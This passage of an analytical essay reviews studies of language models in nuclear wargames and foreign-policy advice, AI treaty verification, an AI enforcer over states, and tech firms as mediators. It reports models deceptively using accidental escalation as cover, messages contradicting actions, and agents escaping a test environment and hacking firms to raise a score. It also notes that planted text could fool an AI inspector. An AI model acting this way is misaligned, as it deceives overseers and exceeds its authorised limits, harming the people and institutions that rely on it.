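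That forecast was less wrong than it looks, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. A rule that randomly made some moves more severe turned this into an all-out attack. Such accidents happened in 86% of games, and only the side whose move had been changed knew it was an accident. Players could have explained this to their opponents, but some treated the confusion as an advantage instead. Claude noted that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, and Gemini planned to take advantage of looking more reckless than it was.

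In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as nuclear use. A few of those cases may have been threats against cities, which rank above a limited strike on the scale. Threats rarely worked, and rivals backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground in any of the 21 games, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

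The rules make this less puzzling. After each turn, the side with the more severe move gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a big enough lead won the game, so conceding could mean losing. The stories also discouraged concessions. In one, each leader was told that allies would defect at any sign of weakness, and in another, that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could strike. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, both leaders could gain by giving ground. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, and John F. Kennedy privately promised to remove American ones from Turkey. The game could not reward such a bargain, so it did not test whether a model would find one.

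The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone do not explain their behavior. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the scenario about allies, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Deadlines may explain some of GPT-5.2's change in behavior, but Payne concedes that they were tied to particular scenarios, including those about first strikes and the fall of the regime. Chupilkin's games give some support to the claim that a deadline makes a model more dangerous, because a known endpoint caused every peace in them to break down.

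### Advice that changes with the question

A government is more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it run a war. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Some, such as Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also often gave more cautious advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. American and Chinese officials who consulted the same model about the same crisis might therefore form different ideas of what was reasonable.

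Several of the same researchers then built a test for nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios with real countries in the leading role. The researchers asked every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended a threat. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

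These rates are far below those in Payne's games, where models fought for territory turn after turn. The more practical finding is that all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. An official who asks once sees only one possible answer and can't tell how much the answers vary. Asking five times would at least reveal the disagreement, though someone would still have to decide which answer was right.

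Language can affect a model's advice even more than chance does. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a game against a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, but in one version the adviser's side was already certain to win, so a strike was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 12 of 30 runs in English, but never in Japanese. In Japanese, its reasoning often included moral costs and millions of lives, which were not in the instructions.

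The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent told the model, in English, to reason in Japanese, it mistakenly launched in 37% of runs. When told to reason in English, an instruction that seems to change nothing, it launched in 93%, more than double the rate without any such instruction.

Prompting in languages other than English did not reliably reduce launches. In the same pointless-strike version, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French. Five of the nine models, including the Chinese systems Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test prompts in Chinese or Russian, the languages that matter most for rivalry with the United States.

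Changes in wording can presumably make a model less aggressive as well as more. Elbaum and Panther tried this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They added two simple measures that required no technical skill to the wargame from an earlier study, and substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since the US government is already using them and users can control the models' tendency to escalate.

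The result weakens the claim that language models are warlike by nature. But instructions can also make a model more escalatory, and a rival cannot see which instructions a ministry has given its model. Less escalation is also not always better advice. If the other state really is an aggressor, as in Jervis's deterrence model, restraint may invite further demands, and GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's games followed this pattern. A good adviser would have to judge whether the other state is an aggressor, and a lower escalation score does not show that a model can do so.

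### From games to governments

The studies don't support assigning each model a fixed temperament. GPT-5 started the most wars in Chupilkin's games, but GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's games without deadlines. In Touchent's test, GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition. Sonnet stayed at peace in all of Chupilkin's basic games, while Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to the level of threats against cities in 64% of its matches in Payne's games. Differences between versions may explain some of this variation, but the rules and instructions probably explain much of it.

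Those instructions usually told the models to win. Lorè and colleagues measured performance only by points, and Touchent told the adviser that its leaders expected victory. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that governments pursue security, legitimacy, prosperity and their own political survival at once, and that deciding what counts as success is partly political. They also argue that multiple-choice tests fail to capture how open-ended negotiation is. A diplomat who dislikes every option can propose a new one, postpone the decision or bring in a third country. None of this was possible in Chupilkin's game, where the players could not offer each other anything.

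The stakes were also imaginary. Payne suggests that the taboo against nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which a model does not feel. It is equally plausible that the models recognized a game and played to win, as people do when they betray their friends in the board game Diplomacy. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, and if a ministry described a real crisis to a model in the language of strategy, the model might still respond as if it were playing a game.

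Results also go out of date quickly, since companies have released newer models than those tested in all these studies, and a ministry's supplier may update a system between one crisis and the next. Pozniak and Sania therefore want repeated testing. They screened the titles and abstracts of nearly 80,000 papers published since 2018 and found 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven of the 12 used stand-ins for real foreign policy, such as the games Diplomacy and Civilization.

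The games differ from real crises most in that they have no human leader. Leaders can reject a model's advice, and their generals and diplomats can argue against it. In an earlier wargame about a clash between the United States and China, which Jensen and colleagues summarize, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That suggests a human would sometimes restrain the model. But people also accept machine advice too readily, as the doctors in the automation-bias experiment did, and a frightened leader might welcome confidently worded advice to strike first.

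Some findings are still useful because they hold whether or not the models behave like statesmen. A language model's actions can contradict its messages even when nobody has instructed it to lie, so a rival has no reason to trust a message more because a machine wrote it. A model's advice can also change with the language of the question, the country named in it, or when someone asks the same question again. A ministry can test for all of these problems before relying on a system.

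The evidence that communication between language models prevents conflict is much weaker. In Chupilkin's experiment, the number of wars fell before any model had read a message. In the study by Lorè and colleagues, the clearest gains came from small models that had been switching between actions for no good reason. Neither experiment tested the situation that matters most for Washington and Beijing, in which two human governments with something to lose read messages that AI helped write.

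Pozniak and Sania propose testing narrower tasks, such as spotting signs of escalation or reviewing the wording of a draft agreement, and comparing people alone, models alone and the two together. For a draft agreement, the test could check whether a system catches every obligation and leaves deliberate ambiguities in place. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may already have run such tests in secret. Secret results might reassure the government that ran the tests, but they could not reassure a rival that never sees them.

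## Can AI make promises between rivals believable?

Even if a rival could see a government's test results, it would still have to decide whether to believe the government's promises. Suppose China announces that it will not train an AI system above a certain size as long as the United States holds back too. If a larger system would bring a military advantage, the two governments face a commitment problem that better wording can't solve, even if the announcement is clear and sincere when China makes it.

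A bank that lends money for a house can check the borrower's income, take the house if the payments stop, and go to a court that will enforce the contract. Governments can sometimes check on and punish each other, but no court has an army to enforce their agreements. Optimists think AI could help governments do both, and perhaps even do the job of a court.

Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the punishment, is greater than the gain. If the chance is 90%, the punishment only has to be slightly larger than the gain, but at 10% it has to be more than ten times as large. The other state also has to learn of the cheating in time, which the declining state in the earlier two-period example would not. Inspectors could help that state more by checking a limit on how fast its rival grew, because the declining state would then learn of a violation while it was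 still strong.

### X-rays at the factory gate

Verification, or checking by inspection or measurement that a state keeps a promise, has worked between enemies before. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection.

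The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the two looked the same from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. Inspectors at missile bases could therefore tell them apart by the pattern of neutrons coming through the canister. Other American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, where they could X-ray containers big enough to hold an SS-20. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on inspecting data centres, treats these arrangements as proof that a treaty can work without trust.

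The X-ray machine might also have revealed secrets about the permitted missile. In March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate it, the Soviets took several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile that broke the ban. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The inspections gave both governments good evidence while they lasted, but nobody could make Russia comply.

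Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking rules on AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* is less hopeful, because nuclear inspectors take physical measurements and nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting what harm an AI system might do. Both can be right, because chips are physical objects, which makes a promise about how much computing a country does easier to check than a promise about how its AI will behave.

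### Finding the chips

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips, so governments can limit training by capping that number. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and monitoring what all of them do.

New advanced chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their circuits. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could reduce the number without a known owner to about a million.

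Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centres in these images. It found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also help because data centres draw a steady load day and night, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too.

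Whether such methods are good enough depends on the limit. Proposals for a ban set it at anywhere from 10²⁴ calculations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach three of the proposed limits, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

| Chips | What an observer might see | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
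|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A shipping container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like a hospital's | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Breaking the loosest computing limit within a year would take a huge site, while a hundred chips in a container could break the strictest. The limits would have to fall over time, because better algorithms achieve the same abilities with less computing. A cheat could split the work among several small sites or disguise a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could hide one under the sea.

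*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips rather than on secret buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. These three need little new technology, but they may fail if only a few loyal people know about the violation.

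### Checking one promise

Suppose the United States and China promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and China declares a data centre with 10,000 chips. Those chips could exceed the limit in about a month, so the Americans need to know how China is using them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way for them to find out without seeing China's secrets. The full system has not been built. Applied to this promise, it would work roughly as follows.

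1. An American device on the data centre's cables turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data but does not reveal what the data are. Chinese computers confirm that only hashes go to the Americans, and the data centre keeps the data.
2. The Americans choose some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
3. The Chinese operators load the data into a sealed room at the data centre. It contains at least three sets of computers, which China, the United States and a third party each trust. Every set confirms that the data match the hashes, so China cannot substitute an innocent record.
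4. The computers repeat the declared calculation. If China declared that the chips were answering users' questions, the same model and questions should produce the same answers.
5. An AI inspector examines whatever simple rules cannot sort, such as whether several small training runs are really pieces of one large run.
6. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, they release only the verdict and the hashes of any suspicious records. If they disagree, nothing comes out and people investigate.

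The Americans can then subtract the hours that the checks show went to permitted work from the known number of hours the chips can run in a year. If too few hours remain for a forbidden training run, China has kept its promise at that site.

A human inspector could do the fifth step but would remember China's secrets afterwards. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that both sides can examine software beforehand and make sure it keeps only what it needs. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable model could serve as a trusted third party if it had no memory between tasks and strict limits on what went in and out. Cankaya cites an early AI inspector, built on Claude, that uses measurements such as power use and temperature to judge whether chips are training a model or running one. Another early inspector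 is allowed to answer only true, false, unsure or error.

*If you can't trust then verify* gives a rule of thumb for random checks: after *n* clean checks, the inspecting side can be 95% sure that less than 3/*n* of the work is forbidden. If 1% were forbidden, for example, the chance that 300 checks would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work equals the output of 1,000 chips, which could reach the limit in ten months. With 300 checks every day, a year of clean results would lower the most that could be forbidden, at the same 95% confidence, to about 0.003% of the work, or the output of three chips.

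Training an AI model is harder to inspect than using one to answer questions. The chips exchange far more data during training, and repeating part of a large run to check it could occupy a whole data centre. China could partly avoid this problem by proving that its chips were busy with something else.

Inspectors could count chips and install cameras as soon as governments let them in. Harack also describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic jointly examined code, then ran it on private data without revealing the data to each other. The demonstration relied on commercial security features that a determined great power might break. Chips that count their own calculations would be more thorough, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop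 and another four years to spread widely enough. Neither special chips nor devices on cables can reveal what happens at a site without them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges this limit for the chips, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a device for the cables, leaves undeclared computers out of its scope.

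### Who would trust the inspector?

Rivals usually inspect each other instead of relying on outsiders. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification arrangements in past two-party agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. If an AI agreement followed this pattern, each government would have to let its rival's equipment into its most valuable data centres.

A country would have good reason to worry about tampered hardware, because researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any components. Cankaya notes that specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust in nuclear inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's design lets each country rely on its own computers, which exchange data through glass fibres that both countries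 can examine.

That works well for repeating a calculation, where computers that haven't been tampered with should get the same result. It works less well for judgement, since a model trained in California and one trained in Hangzhou might reach different conclusions about whether two training runs belong together, even if neither side has cheated. The two countries could train one inspector model jointly, but each would fear that the other had trained it to overlook something, and nobody can yet examine a model thoroughly enough to rule this out. The inspected side could also plant text in its records that causes the model to approve them wrongly.

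Honest errors can also threaten an agreement. If a system makes 10,000 checks a day and one in a million wrongly indicates a violation, it will produce about four false accusations a year. A government that treats each one as cheating will soon wreck the agreement, but if it dismisses them all, a real cheat can pass off a violation as an error. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate, with more disclosure at each stage until they can tell a fault from a violation.

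More disclosure also means more opportunity for spying. In 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. According to War on the Rocks, each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. The spying risk may be greater with AI. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, points out in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that an observer can hardly tell a drone with AI software from one without it. Inspectors might have to look so closely that they would learn the drone's weaknesses.

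Software is also easier to change than a missile. Inspectors who watched workers cut up an SS-20 knew that it would never fly again, but a government can copy a model before destroying it, or retrain it after an inspector has approved it. Comparing hashes would show whether a data centre still runs the approved version, but only while monitoring continues, and it would not detect copies running elsewhere. Uppsala University (2026) therefore favours continuous monitoring of computing, with inspection visits as a backup.

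Inspections can't verify some promises. Either country could prove how many chips it owns, but not what its future leaders will do about Taiwan. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. Breaking a promise might become harder if officials came to depend on such systems, but a government that controls a system can usually change it.

### Automatic punishment

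Engineers could build chips that work only with a digital licence that the authorities must keep renewing. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. A country that broke a training limit would then lose most of its computing power without anyone having to organize sanctions.

The difficulty is deciding who controls the licences. If renewals need every government's approval, any one of them can cripple a rival's data centres by refusing during a quarrel, and if shutdowns need unanimous agreement, a government that cheats can block its own. A majority vote avoids both problems, but the United States and China would each have to accept that other countries could shut down its most important industry. Ansari considers the political objection more serious than the technical one.

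Automatic punishment would also turn the four false accusations a year into four shutdowns. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This would prevent many mistakes but bring back the political bargaining that automation was supposed to avoid.

### Pushing a rival into a good deal

Eric Drexler, an engineer who helped popularize nanotechnology, thinks one rival could push the other into an agreement that benefits both. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he imagines advanced AI designing and building defences on a huge scale, with precisely limited weapons and systems that let a rival verify those limits. Each country could then be safe without threatening the other.

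| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | +95 for both | −100 for the state, +100 for the rival |
| **State seeks domination** | +100 for the state, −100 for the rival | +100 or −100, uncertain for both |

Drexler believes that well-informed rivals who trust each other would cooperate. But by his own numbers, a state that is sure its rival will cooperate gains 5 points by seeking domination instead. If the rival seeks domination, doing the same leads to an even contest, worth 0 on average, which is better than certain defeat. So the state does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does.

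Verification could change this. If a state caught cheating ends up in the even contest, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 5%, which even a weak inspection system might achieve. The threshold is low because Drexler expects AI to create such abundance that victory would add little. He admits that this may undervalue things such as "reclaiming sacred national soil", which matters for Taiwan. If victory were worth 200, the even contest would be worth 50 on average, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 70% to deter cheating.

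The pressure would consist largely of warnings. Drexler uses the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which is a promise to punish, and a warning, which describes what will happen anyway. One government would warn the other that an arms race could destroy them both, publish analysis that anybody could check, and add ordinary diplomatic pressure. Drexler expects resistance from military institutions that exist to win and from leaders who fear being exploited, so he recommends small steps.

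Drexler also writes that a rival that understood the offer and still refused would be signalling possible hostility, and that arming in response would be natural. This advice is dangerous because Beijing might refuse out of doubt that the defences would work, or suspicion of a scheme to get inspectors into its bases. If Washington took the refusal as hostile, it could set off the kind of spiral that Jervis described. Drexler gives little evidence that such defences are possible beyond the maxim that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", which would presumably apply to an attacker's AI too.

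### An enforcer above both

A more radical proposal is that AI could supply the court-like enforcement that agreements between states have lacked. A speculative essay argues for this as a way to free states from the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake a ruling one. The essay credits the idea to Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

The essay starts from the commitment problem, as Fearon and Powell described it. Citizens can rely on contracts because the state punishes people who break them. Some states have created such an authority over themselves, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of military force. Great powers have never found anyone they would all trust with that job. The essay suggests that an AI system in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow the same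 rules indefinitely. The rivals' own AI systems could negotiate the terms, inspect one another and train the enforcer together. Leaders would not need to trust it completely, as long as they preferred it to war or to falling hopelessly behind.

Agreements could begin small and spread until all hard power, meaning the ability to coerce others by force, was under one authority. With no outside rivals and no natural lifespan, that authority could keep control forever. The essay leaves open whether this would be good. The terms would reflect who was strong at the time. If the AI systems were loyal to a few leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could permanently take everything from everyone else.

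The handover to an enforcer has its own commitment problem, because the country that disarms first depends on the other to follow. The two could disarm in small, matching steps, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. But at some point the enforcer would have to become stronger than either country, and after that neither could correct a mistake. Britain could leave the European Union in 2020 because the union had no army to stop it. When eleven American states tried to secede in 1860 and 1861, the federal government fought a war to keep them. People could investigate a false report caused by a hidden flaw in an AI inspector, but a similar flaw in the enforcer might remain for as long as the enforcer existed.

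The enforcer might also come too late. One reader objected that rising stakes could make the fear of losing intolerable and lead to war before anyone reached an agreement. The essay concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse and that one country might gain a decisive lead first, but it argues that higher stakes also give rivals more reason to negotiate. But Ansari cites an estimate that even chips that count their own calculations would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. Governments would need far more confidence in an AI system before they let it control their weapons.

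## Could large technology firms act as go-betweens?

Long before an AI system could enforce agreements between great powers, someone would have to persuade their governments to negotiate. Executives of technology companies that do business in both the United States and China might carry messages between the two governments, or even help them reach a deal.

A go-between needs access to both sides, their trust, some independence from each, and the power to deliver what it offers. Algeria had all of these in the winter of 1980–81, when Iran held 52 American hostages and refused to negotiate directly with the United States. Algeria was on good terms with both governments and independent of them. The final deal put nearly $8 billion of Iranian money into an account at the Bank of England, which could pay it out only after Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran.

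A technology executive could plainly carry a message between rival governments today, but would find it much harder to do what Algeria did. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev summoned William Knox, an executive of the American electrical company Westinghouse who happened to be in Moscow on business. He told Knox that Soviet submarines would sink American ships if the US Navy stopped Soviet ones, and Knox passed this on to Washington.

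Independence can also make a go-between less convincing. Andrew Kydd, one of the scholars who replied to Rosato, showed in 2003 that a mediator who cares only about avoiding war has trouble being believed. In the earlier bargaining example, A makes a low offer because it thinks B is probably weak. A go-between that knows the truth but loses money in any war will always call B strong, so that A makes the safer offer. A will therefore ignore it, and the risk of war stays at 30%. A go-between that wants what A wants will call B strong only when B is strong, so A can believe it and avoid the war. A company with customers in both countries benefits from peace, so its assurances are hard to believe even when they are true.

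### What firms could offer

Companies often know what their AI systems have done before any government does. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. If such agents had broken into a Chinese bank, OpenAI's engineers would have been better placed than any diplomat to show that nobody had ordered an attack.

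Trade gives American and Chinese firms a reason to stay in touch. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and that the American coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Firms can also write technical rules together. Engineers from Huawei and its American competitors have long agreed on standards for mobile networks, because a phone that works in only one country is hard to sell. AI companies could similarly agree on how to test a model or what an incident report should contain. But this work needs permission from governments. After the US government restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American engineers were unsure what they could legally discuss with the company in standards meetings, and the Commerce Department did not clarify this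 until June 2020.

How a firm would behave as a go-between depends partly on its relationship with governments. GZERO Media's *The next great game* describes categories that the political scientist Ian Bremmer set out in 2021. "Globalists" try to win customers and influence everywhere, while "national champions" align themselves with one government's goals. "Techno-utopians" expect technology to make governments obsolete, and some of them aim to replace states.

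Globalists, the firms that look like natural go-betweens, have struggled in recent years. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, a 2025 update, Bremmer wrote that trade barriers and security policy had upended the business models of globalists such as Apple and Tesla. He added that national champions such as Microsoft and Palantir were thriving on their ties to Washington, and that leading techno-utopians, including Elon Musk, had moved from wanting to escape the state to trying to capture it.

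Technology firms would not have to be dominant in world affairs to act as go-betweens, since Algeria was not dominant when it acted as one. Bremmer has argued that technology companies are becoming dominant players, but World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* disputes this.

### A digital Switzerland

Microsoft made the most explicit attempt by a firm to act as a neutral party between states. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention, in which governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure and would report software flaws to manufacturers instead of hoarding them. A new independent body would investigate attacks and publicly name the state responsible. Smith wanted the technology industry to become a neutral "Digital Switzerland" that would defend customers everywhere and refuse to help any government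 carry out attacks.

Microsoft had knowledge to offer and a real grievance. Three months later, the WannaCry worm disabled computers around the world, including in British hospitals, using a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret.

Microsoft's proposed convention was never adopted. United Nations talks on rules for cyberspace broke down in June 2017. In April 2018, 34 companies signed a Cybersecurity Tech Accord and promised not to help governments attack innocent civilians or businesses, but none of them was Chinese or Russian. That November, France launched the Paris Call, a non-binding statement of similar principles. The United States joined in 2021, but China and Russia have not. Microsoft could gather companies and governments that already broadly agreed with it, but it had nothing to offer China or Russia in return for giving up cyberattacks.

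Microsoft did not stay neutral. In 2019 it won a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, which the Pentagon later cancelled and replaced with one that Microsoft shares with other companies. It also helped Ukraine defend its networks after Russia's full-scale invasion. There were good reasons to help, but a neutral country such as Switzerland would not have done so.

Microsoft's business in China then became a liability in the United States. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica revealed that engineers in China were helping to maintain Pentagon computer systems, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skill to check the engineers' work. Microsoft ended the practice within days.

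### Unofficial meetings

Researchers risk less than companies do when they talk to the other side. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, the Financial Times later revealed. In March 2024, leading scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on limits for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

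These contacts continued in October 2026, when Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters, according to Maxwell's summary of a Politico report. Concordia's staff briefed OpenAI employees on China's approach to AI safety. Google DeepMind has taken part in other discussions that Concordia hosted. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did too.

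The question is useful, but Concordia cannot answer it on behalf of the Chinese government, and OpenAI cannot make the offer on behalf of the American government. Ng can describe how seriously Chinese researchers take the risks. An American who hears this from several Chinese engineers, with technical details that would be hard to invent, learns more than an official statement would convey.

The influence of unofficial talks on policy is hard to trace. Scholars from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began discussing military AI in 2019, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The scholars may have helped by finding wording that both governments could accept. But the United States had already adopted much the same policy in 2022, so the agreement is weak evidence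 that the talks changed anyone's mind.

The Cold War offers a better precedent. At the Pugwash conferences and similar meetings in the 1960s, American scientists tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. Historians give the scientists some of the credit. Their success took years and depended on Soviet scientists who had access to their own leaders. AI researchers may have similar access, but they may have less time, because AI is changing much faster than missiles did.

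### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had far more power over events than any of these researchers. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it shipped terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service to Ukraine, which kept the government and army connected. Later that year, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea so it could attack Russian warships with naval drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

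Bremmer calls this an unelected billionaire single-handedly altering the course of a war. The early help probably did alter its course. The refusal may have mattered less, since Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with drones that October and later drove much of it out of Crimea.

Musk also tried to act as a peacemaker. In October 2022 he proposed on Twitter that Russia keep Crimea, that Ukraine become neutral, and that the United Nations rerun Russia's annexation votes in other occupied regions. The Kremlin welcomed the proposal, and Ukrainian leaders were furious. Musk had access to both governments and controlled Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine badly needed. But a go-between with that much power over one side resembles a party to the conflict, and Ukrainian officials had to wonder whether he would cut their service if they rejected his terms.

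The episode does show that a company can restrain a war without its government's approval, at least for a while. SpaceX had that independence for about a year. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service under contract, which gave officials more say over it.

### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has a stronger commercial interest than almost any other company in keeping America and China talking. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that America is better off if Chinese developers use American chips than if they switch to Huawei's.

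In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened chip made for that market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July, and the company announced that it would get the licences. In August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share.

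This lobbying succeeded, but Huang brought back no concession from China. Beijing also distrusted the chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that it did, but officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had already added to the distrust by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese officials could judge Nvidia by what the US government said, however sincere Huang was.

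After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, Trump cast his own government as the go-between, describing it as a kind of referee between Nvidia and China. Xi has not needed Nvidia to speak for him. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests when he visited Washington in September 2026.

Two months later, in November, Huang lost his position after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. Some suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after his removal. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang disclosed that Trump had phoned him twice during his absence. Mollman and Feldman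 (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

The Senate hearing was mainly about smuggling. In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. At the hearing, he said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged it. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. The congressional investigation continues.

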